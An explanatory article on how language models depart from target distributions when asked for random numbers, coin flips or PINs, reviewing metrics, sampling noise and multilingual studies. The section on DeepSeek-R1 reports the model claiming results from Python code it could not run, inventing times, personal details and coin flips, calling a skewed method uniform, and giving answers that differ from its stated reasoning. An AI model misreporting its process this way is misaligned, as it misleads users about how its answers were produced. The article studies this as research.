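# Random numbers, coin flips and name draws as tests of directional bias in language models

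## What a known-target task is, and what would count as a directional bias

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. People use it to answer questions, write code and make choices for them. Some of those choices should be arbitrary, such as breaking a tie, flipping a coin, picking a number between 1 and 10 or drawing a name from a list. Language models tend to handle these requests badly, and their errors follow a pattern. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked several chat-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. All of the versions gave 7 disproportionately often, and one gave it most of the time.

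A known-target task is a request whose correct answer frequencies are known before anyone runs the test. For example, a fair coin should come up heads half the time, and an integer drawn uniformly from 1 to 10 should be 7 one time in ten. The probabilities of all the possible answers form the task's target distribution. A directional bias is a repeated departure from that distribution in the same direction, such as towards heads, towards 7 or away from round numbers.

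### How a model turns a request into an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(x) = exp(z_x / T) / Σ_y exp(z_y / T)

Here z_x is the logit of token x, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. A sampling program then draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

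At temperature T = 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures sharpen them and higher ones flatten them. Suppose each number is a single token, and a model gives 7 a probability of 0.46 and each of the other nine numbers 0.06. The share of 7 rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.24 at T = 2, and it approaches 1 as T approaches zero. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the options, so it can exaggerate or mask a lean but not reverse it. At temperature zero, even a model that puts 0.51 on heads and 0.49 on tails will answer heads on every flip. Test results are therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is reported.

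Raising the temperature is a poor fix, because it flattens the probabilities across the whole vocabulary, not just the ten valid numbers. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus (2022) tried it on an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same reply every time to a question about whether bugs are real. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the samples stayed close to the stock reply until they broke down into word salad.

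*D-Models and E-Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) separates three easily confused distributions: the one the task requires, the one the network computes at each step, and the frequencies in the finished output. A bias in the output may come from the network or from the sampling settings. A researcher who has access to the logits can compute the network's contribution to the bias exactly, but otherwise has to repeat the prompt many times and count the answers.

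There are two ways to collect many answers from a model. Independent draws are separate requests for one answer each, with no memory of earlier answers. Batch generation is one request for a long list, so each item can depend on the items before it. A model whose first answer is always 7 will give only 7s in independent draws, but in a list it can balance the first 7 by choosing other numbers afterwards. An even distribution within a list is therefore weak evidence about what the model would do if asked once.

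The models come in two kinds, base checkpoints and instruction-tuned checkpoints. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers produce them. In pre-training, developers train a network to predict the next piece of text in books, news articles, code and forum conversations. The result is a base checkpoint. Given a question, it continues whatever document the question seems to belong to, which may not involve answering it. In post-training, developers feed the network dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it until the assistant's replies are closer to what they want. The result is an instruction-tuned checkpoint, the kind people use in a chat window. Comparing the two shows at which stage a bias arose.

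### Why a coin is a cleaner test than an opinion

Suppose a model sides with one party in 60 percent of its answers on tax policy. Whether that is a bias depends on what the share should have been, and reasonable people disagree about whether to compare it with an even split, the share among voters or the share among economists. Factual questions avoid this dispute because they have one right answer, but a model should give that answer every time, and how much its answers vary shows how confident or ignorant it is rather than what it prefers.

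A coin has neither problem. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) contrast a sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in a city, which has one correct ending, with a sentence about the outcome of a coin flip, which has a correct distribution of endings. They built thousands of prompts in which the text fixes the probabilities. In one, somebody reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability that the next word is "red" should be about 50 percent, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 99.7 percent.

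No single answer in such a test is wrong, since "red" is a valid outcome for that bag and 7 is a valid random number. The fault appears only across many answers. Lovering and colleagues give the example of a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones. Each diner is content, but the other restaurants lose out. The fault could also survive training, because a person who rates one reply at a time has no reason to mark down a 7.

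### Scoring the answers

Write p(x) for the probability or observed frequency of answer x, q(x) for its target, and N for the number of options. The most readable score is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|

The score is the share of probability that would have to move between answers to match the target, so a perfect match scores 0. With a uniform target over N options, a model that always gives the same answer gets the worst possible score, 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for a coin, 0.9 for ten options and 0.99 for a hundred. Because this maximum depends on N, Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of number choice in open models, also divides the score by it when comparing ranges.

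A second score looks at spread. The entropy of a distribution is H(p) = −Σ_x p(x) ln p(x), measured in nats, and its maximum over N options is ln N, which only the uniform distribution reaches. The entropy deficit is the gap:

D = ln N − H(p)

The target probability is 0.1 for each of the ten numbers. The model with 0.46 on 7 and 0.06 on each of the other nine puts 0.36 too much on 7 and 0.04 too little on each of the others, which also adds up to 0.36. The total variation distance is half the sum of these two amounts, or 0.36, which is 40 percent of the maximum. The model's entropy is 0.46 × 0.777 + 0.54 × 2.813 ≈ 1.88 nats, about 0.43 nats below the target's entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

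Both scores would stay the same if the 0.46 moved from 7 to 3, 1 or 10, because each sum would still contain the same terms. A distance measures how far a model is from the target but not in which direction. Two models with opposite biases can therefore both score 0.36. A single model can also score 0.36 in both English and Japanese while favouring a different number in each, in which case it fails consistently but has no consistent directional bias.

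The chi-squared test answers a different question, whether chance could explain the observed counts. If O(x) is the number of times answer x came up and E(x) the number expected, the statistic is

χ² = Σ_x (O(x) − E(x))² / E(x)

and a perfect sampler averages N − 1. With 100 draws the example model would be expected to give 46 sevens and 6 of everything else, and χ² would be 144. On ten options, a perfect sampler exceeds 16.9 only one time in twenty. The statistic grows in proportion to the number of draws, however: the same proportions would give 2,160 with 1,500 draws. A large value can mean a strong lean or simply a patient experimenter, and values from experiments of different sizes do not compare. The test is also weak against small leans. A coin that lands heads 53 percent of the time needs roughly 1,070 flips before counts in exactly that proportion cross the usual threshold.

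Recovering the direction requires a signed contrast. For a coin, this is the share of heads minus one half. For a range of numbers, there are many possible contrasts. One is the average answer, which for the example model is 6.1 when 7 is the favourite and 4.5 when 3 is. The target is 5.5, so the average separates the two cases that the distances merged. Ansari uses ratios, dividing the probability of the first or last number by the average probability of the numbers between them, or the probability of a set, such as the multiples of 10, by its fair share. A ratio below 1 means avoidance.

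Signed contrasts can mislead when a model has one favourite number, so a claim about a class of numbers needs to be checked with the favourite removed. In the example, the share of odd numbers is 0.70 only because the favourite, 7, is odd, and it would also be 0.70 if the favourite were 3. Ansari found the same effect in real data. On the range 1 to 5, an uncontrolled comparison put odd numbers ahead of even ones by a factor of 7.32, because 3 was the modal (most probable) answer in 30 of 33 test conditions. The endpoint ratio has the same weakness. The example model gives 1 the same probability as 2, 5 or 8, but the ratio of 1 to the average interior number is 0.55 because 7 raises the average. With 7 removed, the ratio is 1.

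A preference for a position can also be mistaken for a preference for a word. If every prompt offers "heads or tails", a model that repeats the first option will look like a model that favours heads. Lovering and colleagues ran every pair of options in both orders and balanced the numbers so that the first option was the more likely one in half of the cases. Without this balancing, the results could not show whether a model was picking the first option, the second option or the more likely one. GPT-4o-mini often picked the first option whatever the numbers were, while Llama 3.1 8B tended to pick the second. The effect of position also depended on the word. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the more likely colour when "white" came first, and the first colour when "white" came second.

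All these scores depend on the model giving valid answers. Researchers usually discard invalid replies and rescale the rest, so if the valid share is small, the rescaled score describes very little of the model's behavior. The model that looked most uniform in Ansari's data, a base checkpoint from Mistral, had a total variation distance of 0.061 on the range 1 to 30. It gave a bare valid number only 2.7 percent of the time, and Ansari excluded it.

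Papers also define these measures differently. Gu and colleagues divide the sum of the differences by the number of options, while the usual formula divides it by two, so the example would score 0.072 on their scale. Lovering and colleagues define relative entropy as the model's entropy minus the target's, so for a uniform target it is the entropy deficit with its sign reversed. This measure alone can mislead when the target probabilities are unequal. For example, a model that should choose red one third of the time and blue two thirds, but does the reverse, has a relative entropy of zero, the same as a model that matches the target.

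### What sampling noise alone produces

Even a perfect sampler will, on average, have a total variation distance above zero. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 50 by about four on average, which is a distance of 0.04. Misses in opposite directions do not cancel because distances cannot be negative, and the noise grows with the number of options.

In 100 draws from 1 to 100, a sample that matched the uniform target exactly would contain each number once. The total variation distance is the sum of the shortfalls, meaning the probability missing from every number that came up too seldom. (The surpluses add up to the same amount, which is why the formula includes one half.) A number can fall short only by not appearing at all, and its shortfall is then 0.01, so the distance equals the share of the hundred numbers that never came up. A given number fails to come up in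 one draw with probability 0.99 and in all hundred draws with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.366. The expected distance for a perfect random number generator is therefore about 0.37.

When each option has an expected count of several or more, √((N − 1) / 2πn) is a good approximation for n draws. Some expected distances for a perfect uniform sampler:

| Number of options | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | 10,000 draws |
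|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a coin) | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.040 |

A distance of 0.36 from 100 draws is therefore strong evidence of bias with ten options, but no evidence of bias with a hundred. This is a practical problem because, according to Ansari, earlier sampling studies typically made around 100 calls per configuration. In 100 fair draws from 1 to 100, the most frequent number will usually appear four times or more, so a single run will always seem to have a favourite. A fair sampler is unlikely to produce the same favourite in the next run.

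Signed contrasts work better here because their errors average out over repeated runs, since a fair sample is as likely to have too many heads as too few. A single run of 100 flips still has a wide margin of error, and anything from 40 to 60 heads is unremarkable. A lean counts as directional when it exceeds that margin, keeps the same sign in fresh samples, and remains when the order of the options is reversed.

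### The target may depend on who is supposed to be answering

Calling the target "known" assumes that the model is meant to carry out the instruction, in which case the correct distribution is uniform. A base checkpoint is trained to predict text, and the text that follows a request for a random number is mostly human answers, which favour some numbers over others. In survey data that Ansari cites, 28.4 percent of 1,770 respondents chose 7 when asked for a digit from 0 to 9. A model that reproduced those answers faithfully would predict people very well but would be at least 0.18 away from uniform.

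janus raised this objection in 2022 against the very tests in that post. The prompt was a question asking for a random integer between 0 and 100, followed by the opening words of a reply. OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight preference for 42, and the later instruction-following model text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. But the prompt did not specify how the answerer had come by the number. If it was the first number to enter someone's head, then it is unclear how random the correct prediction ought to be.

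So the wording decides which target applies. After a chat request for a random number, a model following the instruction should sample from the uniform distribution, while a model predicting the text should sample from some mixture of what people and earlier assistants have replied. In a forum thread where a user invites others to name a random number, nobody has instructed the model to do anything, so uniform is the wrong standard for the next post. If the text is a call to Python's random-number function with the output left blank, the two targets nearly coincide, because the most likely next characters are what the function would have printed. They may not match perfectly, since tutorials reprint the same outputs and a text predictor could pick that up. Formatting can matter even more than wording. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers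 that set off a user's message in a chat. The model treated the request as a string inside a Python notebook file and completed the file.

Only prompts where the targets coincide can distinguish imitation from failure, and janus tried two kinds. In the first, the answerer reported the roll of a fair die, but text-davinci-002 still produced a lopsided distribution, this time favouring the highest number. That is hard to attribute to people's habits when picking numbers, though people who write about dice may prefer to record dramatic rolls. In the second, the model had to act as a Python interpreter, and its distribution became relatively flat, flatter than the base model's on the same prompt. Placing the same code inside a chat removed much of the improvement. These are one person's informal tests of old models, but the interpreter result shows that an inability to produce roughly flat distributions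 cannot alone explain the model's peaked distributions in other formats.

Lovering and colleagues describe the idea that a model's probabilities should match the numbers in its context as a "normative assumption", which seems right. The assumption is easy to defend when an instruction-tuned checkpoint receives a plain request, since the user asked for a fair draw and did not get one. For a base checkpoint, distance from uniform describes the output without showing that it is wrong. The objection doesn't affect the measurements, only the inference from "not uniform" to "mistaken".

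### What four explanations predict

A lean that passes all these checks could have four explanations. The first is approximation error, where the network fails to match its target. The second is imitation, where the network does match its target, but the target is human text that has the same lean. The third is a habit that post-training added unintentionally. The fourth is the preference of a persona, a character whose traits the model reproduces. Marks and colleagues argue that an assistant is such a character, which post-training selects and refines from the many that a network learns to simulate. If so, a lean towards 7 could be one of the assistant's traits, just as it could be a trait of a character in a novel.

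They differ in where the lean should persist.

| Explanation | Change of format | Change of language | Base against tuned checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Shifts with small changes of wording, unless the error has a direction | No reason for agreement beyond shared patterns in the data | Already in the base checkpoint, smaller with more training data |
| Imitation of text | Follows the type of document; fades when the text is program output | Follows the habits of people writing in each language | Already in the base checkpoint |
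| Habit from later training | Strongest in the chat format | Carries over as far as the training does | Weak or absent before post-training |
| Persona's preference | Follows the character, and what each outcome means to it | Stable if the same character answers | Appears with the character |

The first row needs its exception because approximation error is not always random scatter. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) showed this in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, using an artificial language whose true probabilities they could compute. They trained one network on 1.5 million sentences from the web and defined the language as that network's output. They then trained new networks on a million sentences sampled from it, and compared the new networks' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences. The error for each sentence was the logarithm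 of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the true one, so negative values meant underestimation and random scatter would have centred on zero. The networks systematically underestimated sentences of the language, the rare ones most severely, and tended to overestimate ill-formed strings. More training data weakened the effect but did not remove it.

This result comes from small networks and whole sentences, so it does not directly show a preference for 7. But if rare material generally loses probability, a number that is uncommon in writing could come up too seldom across formats and models without any habit or preference behind it. Consistency is therefore evidence only against random error. A better test of directional error is whether the lean follows how often each number occurs in the training text.

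Imitation and later training are also hard to separate, since people write much of the material for post-training. Ansari considers it natural to suppose that this material carries human number habits into the tuned checkpoint, but did not test the idea. A lean that first appears after post-training may still come from imitation, but of a smaller group of writers. Later training also covers more than one method. janus at first attributed the preference for 97 to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards the replies human raters prefer, but later added a correction that text-davinci-002 had apparently not been trained this way. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-003, which was trained this way, does not collapse onto 97 on that prompt.

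The persona explanation makes the most distinctive prediction, because a preference is for an outcome and not for the word that names it. If something the assistant favours is attached first to heads and then to tails, a lean caused by preference should switch sides, while a lean caused by verbal habit should stay on the same side. Marks and colleagues describe a coin-flip test like this, in which the lean followed the assistant's preferred task. When the request is only for a number from 1 to 10, the character gains nothing from any answer, so a lean can at most reveal a taste for certain numbers. Under the persona explanation, the network can also fail to carry out what the character intends. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author who makes a character state a false boiling point for water because the author does not know the true one. Similarly, an assistant character might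 intend a fair draw, and the network might still produce a 7.

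## Single random numbers requested in seven languages

Whether a lean towards 7 persists across languages depends on what causes it. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) provides data for checking this, from six models asked for single random numbers in seven languages.

Five of the models answer directly: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-4. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning first. The study used a small, 14-billion-parameter version built on Alibaba's Qwen architecture. All six models were available by early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

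The English prompt was "Give me a random number between 1 and X", where X was 5, 10 or 100, followed by a request to return only the number. Coronado-Blázquez translated the prompt into Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Spanish, and used temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0. Each combination of model, language, range and temperature got 100 independent draws, for a total of 6 × 7 × 3 × 6 × 100 = 75,600 calls. Of these, 1,800 do not count because Phi-4 answered the Japanese prompt with lists of numbers or text about numbers.

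The prompt did not specify a whole number or tell the model to be truly random. Every model gave whole numbers anyway, so a uniform distribution over the integers is the natural target.

### What the languages have in common

| Range | Most popular answers | Where the answers fell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 and 4 | almost never on 1 or 5 |
| 1 to 10 | 5 and 7 | mostly from 4 to 8 |
| 1 to 100 | 37, 47 and 73 | mostly from 20 to 90 |

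When asked for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 each gave 7 in about 80 percent of their calls, compared with the 10 percent expected from a uniform random draw. For numbers from 1 to 5, every model gave 3 most often when asked in Spanish. None of them gave 1, and only DeepSeek-R1 gave 5, about 1 percent of the time.

The models avoided numbers near both ends of the range, not only the endpoints themselves. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 ever chose one below 20 or above 90, and they rarely did, although those numbers make up 29 percent of the range. Most models also tended to choose numbers above 50.

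Chance cannot explain departures from uniform this large. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 in Spanish gave the set of 100 answers closest to uniform, and a fair sampler would produce a set that uneven about twice in 10¹⁵ attempts.

That set is also odd because its temperature was only 0.1. At that setting, a model that splits its answers 50, 30 and 20 percent between three numbers at T = 1 should give the first number 99 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini behaved roughly as expected. When asked in Chinese for a number from 1 to 10, it gave only one answer at the lowest temperature and six different ones at the highest. But Llama 3.1 and Mistral gave much the same spread of answers at both temperatures. Coronado-Blázquez suggests that the models differ in training or in how they generate text. A simpler possibility is that the temperature setting had no effect on some of the models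 that ran on a local computer. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini ran on their developers' servers instead. The paper reports no check of this possibility.

### Where the languages differ

Gemini 2.0 shows the largest differences between languages. At T = 2.0 on the range 1 to 10, it gave 7 in all 100 English calls, and in 92 of 100 calls in Hindi, 80 in Russian, 57 in French, 54 in Spanish and 34 in Japanese. Two samples of this size can easily differ by 14 points through chance alone, so the gap between French and Spanish could easily be chance, but the gap between English and Japanese is far too large for that. Gemini 2.0 favoured 7 in all six languages, since even 34 percent is more than three times the 10 percent expected from a uniform draw.

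In other cases the favourite number changed. On 1 to 5, Gemini 2.0 preferred 1 when asked in Japanese, and 3 was the only other number it gave. This reverses the usual avoidance of endpoints at the lower end of the range. On 1 to 10, DeepSeek-R1 preferred 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian. On 1 to 100, Llama 3.1 repeatedly chose numbers from 42 to 47 and from 81 to 87 in several languages, but it gave numbers above 87 only in some of them, including Chinese and French.

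Coronado-Blázquez attributes the shared favourites to human habits in the training text, and the differences between languages to the training text in each one. This is plausible, but the study's design cannot confirm it. The paper cites surveys of people's number choices without breaking them down by language, so it gives no evidence that Japanese speakers favour 1 or that Russian speakers favour 8.

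Each language also had only one translation, so an effect of the language cannot be separated from an effect of the particular sentence. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, tried 18 wordings of a request for a number between 1 and 30 on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model usually favoured 17, but one wording shifted it to 23 and another to 15. Attributing a change between English and Chinese to the language would therefore require several translations. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes a suitable method, which is to have a chatbot write 100 versions of the request, drop the unreliable ones and average the model's probabilities over the rest.

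The software around a model can also affect its answers. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, Gemini's consumer app tended to answer 3 in Spanish and 4 in English, which did not match the results from the developer interface. Coronado-Blázquez could not tell whether the app used a different version of the model or processed the answers.

### The randomness index

To compare models and languages, Coronado-Blázquez combines several statistics into one score:

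RI = (R* × σ* × H*) / (log(range) × √T)

R* is the number of different answers given, divided by the number allowed. σ* is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean. H* is the entropy of the answers as a share of its maximum. The range is 5, 10 or 100, and T is the temperature. A higher score should mean more random answers. The formula divides by √T to offset the extra variety expected at higher temperatures.

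A score of zero means that the model gave the same number every time. Other scores are much harder to interpret because they also depend on temperature. A set of answers given at T = 0.1 scores 4.5 times as high as an identical set given at T = 2.0. Mistral at T = 0.1 in Spanish was the least biased case on 1 to 10, according to the index. Since Mistral's answers hardly changed with temperature, the index's adjustment for temperature may be the whole reason that the lowest temperature scored best.

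The standard deviation causes a different problem because it measures how far apart the answers are, not whether they are equally likely. If one model splits its answers evenly between 1 and 5, and another between 3 and 4, both use two of the five numbers, have the same entropy, and are 0.6 from uniform in total variation distance. But σ* is 0.67 for the first and 0.14 for the second, so the first scores 4.7 times as high. Dividing by the mean also raises the scores of models that choose small numbers. A model that splits its answers evenly between 1 and 2 scores three times as high as one that splits them evenly between 4 and 5.

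The perfect score also depends on the range. With natural logarithms (the paper does not give the base) and T = 1, perfectly uniform answers score 0.29 on 1 to 5, 0.23 on 1 to 10 and 0.12 on 1 to 100. Part of any drop in score from a smaller range to a larger one therefore comes from the formula.

A perfect sampler would average about 0.45 across the six temperatures on the 1 to 5 range and 0.35 on the 1 to 10 range. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest averages on both ranges, at 0.06 and 0.05, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.004 and 0.002. The index is good enough to show that all of the models were far from random.

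The evidence is too weak to rank the languages. Japanese came first on both ranges, with averages of 0.05 and 0.04, and Coronado-Blázquez calls it the least biased language. However, its average on 1 to 5 depends heavily on a single score of 0.16 from DeepSeek-R1 and leaves out Phi-4, which scored low in most other languages. Dropping both models from every language's average moves Japanese to fifth place on 1 to 5 and to second on 1 to 10, behind Hindi, which leads because of one score of 0.11 from Mistral.

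### What 100 calls can show on the range 1 to 100

Even a perfect sampler would produce only about 63 different numbers in 100 draws from 1 to 100. Coronado-Blázquez acknowledged that the sample looks small and repeated the English test on GPT-4o-mini with 1,000 calls. At a temperature of 0.8, the original 100 calls had produced 8 different numbers, and the 1,000 calls produced 10.

Getting only 8 different numbers in 100 calls gives a total variation distance from uniform of 0.92, compared with the 0.37 expected from noise alone. The same few numbers recurred in the fresh sample taken at each temperature and appear as stripes in the plots.

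A single run of 100 calls cannot rank close favourites such as 37, 47 and 73, since two numbers that come up 12 and 17 times may well be equally likely. A missing number does not prove that the model avoids it, as a number with a true probability of 3 percent will be absent from 5 percent of such runs. A missing block of numbers is stronger evidence, because a fair sampler would miss every number from 88 to 100 only about once in a million runs.

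### How DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about its choice

DeepSeek-R1 sometimes took several minutes to produce a single number. On the range 1 to 100, its reasoning included up to 40 candidates in one call. Coronado-Blázquez read the reasoning and estimated how often each method of choosing a number appeared. Many calls included several methods.

| Proposed method | Approximate share of calls |
|---|---|
| Run Python's random-number function | over 60% |
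| Roll dice, flip coins or spin a wheel | 60% |
| Pick a number by instinct | 60% |
| Turn a word into a number, for instance by counting its letters | 50% |
| Use the date or time | 30% |
| Use a birthday, phone number or other personal detail | 30% |
| Use digits of pi | 10% |
| Choose something central | 10% |

The model could not carry out most of these methods. It could not run Python, but in many calls it wrote the code and then claimed to have a result. It also had no clock, but in one trace it gave the time as 3:14:23 PM, divided the 23 seconds by 5 and answered with the remainder, 3, which was already the most common answer for that range. In other traces, it mentioned a birthday on the 15th, or added the last two digits of an area code (55) to those of a phone number (12) to get 67.

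In one trace, the model uses a more careful method, turning seven coin flips into a binary number from 0 to 127. It adds 1 to results up to 99 and subtracts 28 from results of 100 or more. Every number from 72 to 99 can then come up in two ways and every other number in only one, so even real coins would give a number in that range 44 percent of the time instead of 28. The model nevertheless claims that the method treats all numbers from 1 to 100 alike. It also makes up the seven flips itself, and it ends with 74.

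The model's final answer often differed from the number its reasoning had settled on. One trace ends by choosing 45 and another by choosing 53, but in both cases the model then gave a completely different number. The trace is therefore a poor guide to how the model arrived at its answer. Coronado-Blázquez suggests that after a long and contradictory trace, the network no longer gives enough weight to the last step.

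### Why longer reasoning did not remove the bias

The same network predicted the dice, dates and phone numbers in these traces, so they had biases of their own. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related idea by asking models for strings of 16 random characters to use as a source of randomness. Every model used some characters far too often and others too seldom. A birthday is probably a worse source because it has fewer possible values, and some of them appear much more often in writing.

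Still, a long trace contains a lot of randomness, since the sampler draws thousands of tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning varied widely from call to call. The problem seems to be that the model judged each candidate by whether it looked random. In a trace that Coronado-Blázquez reproduces in full, it rejected 14 as too low and 10 as too obvious, suggested that 42 might be too clichéd, and settled on 43. If most traces apply similar standards, different lines of reasoning will lead to the same few unremarkable numbers.

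Telling a model not to pick its favourite number does not help much, because another takes its place. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model, asked for a random number from 1 to 100, gave 42 in 78 percent of calls. When the prompt told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent of calls.

Reasoning may have made DeepSeek-R1's answers slightly more varied. The model had the highest average index on 1 to 5, and in one set of English calls it gave every number from 1 to 10 at least once, along with a 12. But Coronado-Blázquez did not run the same model with its reasoning switched off, so the extra variety could come from something else about the model.

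*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that sufficiently powerful models can produce fairly random numbers when their reasoning works through the steps of a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, or seed, into a sequence of random-looking numbers. This method takes a lot of computation and still needs a seed. If the model chooses the seed, that choice is subject to the same bias as any other number it picks.

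### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the full seven-language design. The closest is a benchmark in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where Kimi K2.5 gave a range of integers in English but the same integer every time in Chinese. So language can also have a large effect on newer models' answers, though not necessarily in the same direction as in Gemini.

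*The Randomness Floor* (Hryszko, 2026) used ordinary text instead of number requests, measuring how strongly Qwen-2.5 32B concentrated its next-token probabilities when given Wikipedia prompts in five languages. On a scale from 0 (uniform) to 1 (a single certain token), English scored lowest at 0.33 and Arabic highest at 0.41. Polish scored 0.40, although it uses the same part of the model's token vocabulary as English, so tokenization cannot easily explain the gap between them. This supports the idea that language has an effect of its own. But Gemini gave only 7s in English, the least concentrated language here, so a model's general level of concentration in a language may be a poor guide to its random numbers.

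Newer tests in English mostly confirm the favourites on the smaller ranges. In Ansari's tests of open models, 7 was the most common answer on 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 instruction-tuned conditions, and 3 was similarly dominant on 1 to 5. The results on 1 to 100 matched the earlier favourites less closely, with 42 leading in more conditions than 73 (six), 47 (two) or 37 (one). Favourites on wide ranges may also change within a single product. *LLMs have favorites numbers*, an informal test, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo chose 47 most often in April 2024, whereas another group's test had found 42 in October 2023. This counts against Coronado-Blázquez's suggestion that such biases stay the same as developers update their models, though the two tests may have used different prompts.

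How strongly a model avoids extremes also depends on context. In *Prompting Luck*, Bergqvist, Nørgaard and Nelander (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b act as a slot machine with numbers from 1 to 10. The number 10 made up only 1.7 percent of the results in one game mode and 8.8 percent in the other. When the prompt called 10 a lucky number, its share rose to 15 or 16 percent in both modes. Mentioning that it was 10 o'clock had no such effect, so the model was not just repeating a number it had read.

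## Coins, dice, PIN codes and names

A bias towards 7 has no obvious counterpart in coin flips, because neither side of a coin is a middle value or a round number. A model that is biased on both tasks might concentrate its answers too much on any request, with an unrelated favourite each time, so that only the size of the bias is comparable between tasks. Its favourites might instead share a property that exists in several formats, such as coming first in a list or lying away from the ends, which would give the biases a common direction.

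### Seven models on coins and integers

Zheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Their June 2026 benchmark contains 200 requests for a random choice, half text-only and half with an image. They ran each request 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 on seven models: GPT 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4 Fast, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Doubao Seed 1.6. The models had to reply with only their choice, without written reasoning. Three of the text requests have targets that are easy to check: a fair coin toss, a whole number from −10 to 10, and a four-digit PIN.

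The main score is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum possible value. It ranges from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (all answers equally common). Zheng and colleagues call it the Randomness Index, but it differs from the index Coronado-Blázquez used, so "normalized entropy" is a less confusing name.

On the integers, Claude gave the same number in all 50 calls in both English and Chinese, so it scored 0 in each. Kimi scored 0 in Chinese and 0.73 in English. Zheng and colleagues describe Kimi's English answers as nearly uniform, which overstates how even they were. With 21 options, a score of 0.73 means an entropy of 0.73 × ln 21 ≈ 2.22 nats, about the same as a model that chose evenly among only nine of the numbers. A perfect sampler would average about 0.93 in 50 draws. Doubao and Qwen came closest to uniform in English, with scores above 0.80.

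Most models gave 3, 7, −3 and −7 too often, so the usual preference for 3 and 7 on positive ranges seems to extend to their negatives. The paper does not give the exact shares.

The coin results cover four languages. The table shows how often each model gave its more common side.

| Model | English | Chinese | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 84% | 54% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
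| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 98% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% | 70% | 78% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% | 64% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% | 66% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% | 54% | 72% |

In about 97 percent of runs of 50 flips, a fair coin lands on its more common side at most 64 percent of the time. Only seven of the 28 results fall within that limit, so most of these coins are biased. A few of the smaller imbalances, such as Grok's 66 percent in English, could still be due to chance.

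The favored side often changed with the language. Qwen gave heads in 32 percent of flips in English, 74 percent in Chinese and 28 percent in Spanish. Claude gave almost nothing but tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but favored heads in French. These differences are too large to be chance, though each language again seems to have had only one version of the prompt.

The size of the bias carried over between formats better than its direction, at least in the extreme cases. Claude's answers were the most concentrated of any model's on the coin, the integers and the PIN, and its normalized entropy over all 100 text requests averaged 0.11 in English and 0.09 in Chinese. Kimi averaged 0.78 in English and 0.18 in Chinese, so its collapse on the Chinese integers was part of a wider pattern of low variety in Chinese. Milder biases carried over less consistently. GPT 5.1's coin was nearly fair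 in Chinese and lopsided in English, yet its answers over the whole text set were less varied in Chinese (0.47) than in English (0.60).

### What 50 PIN codes can show

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. Zheng and colleagues report scores above 0.87 for most models and 0.99 for Qwen in both languages, and describe this as near-perfect uniformity. Claude scored below 0.27 because it kept repeating one PIN.

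The high scores cannot come from the formula in the paper. Fifty draws can produce at most 50 different PINs, which gives an entropy of ln 50 ≈ 3.91 nats. Dividing that by ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 gives a maximum score of 0.42. The calculation may have divided by ln 50 instead, in which case a score of 0.99 would mean that one or two PINs came up twice and the rest once.

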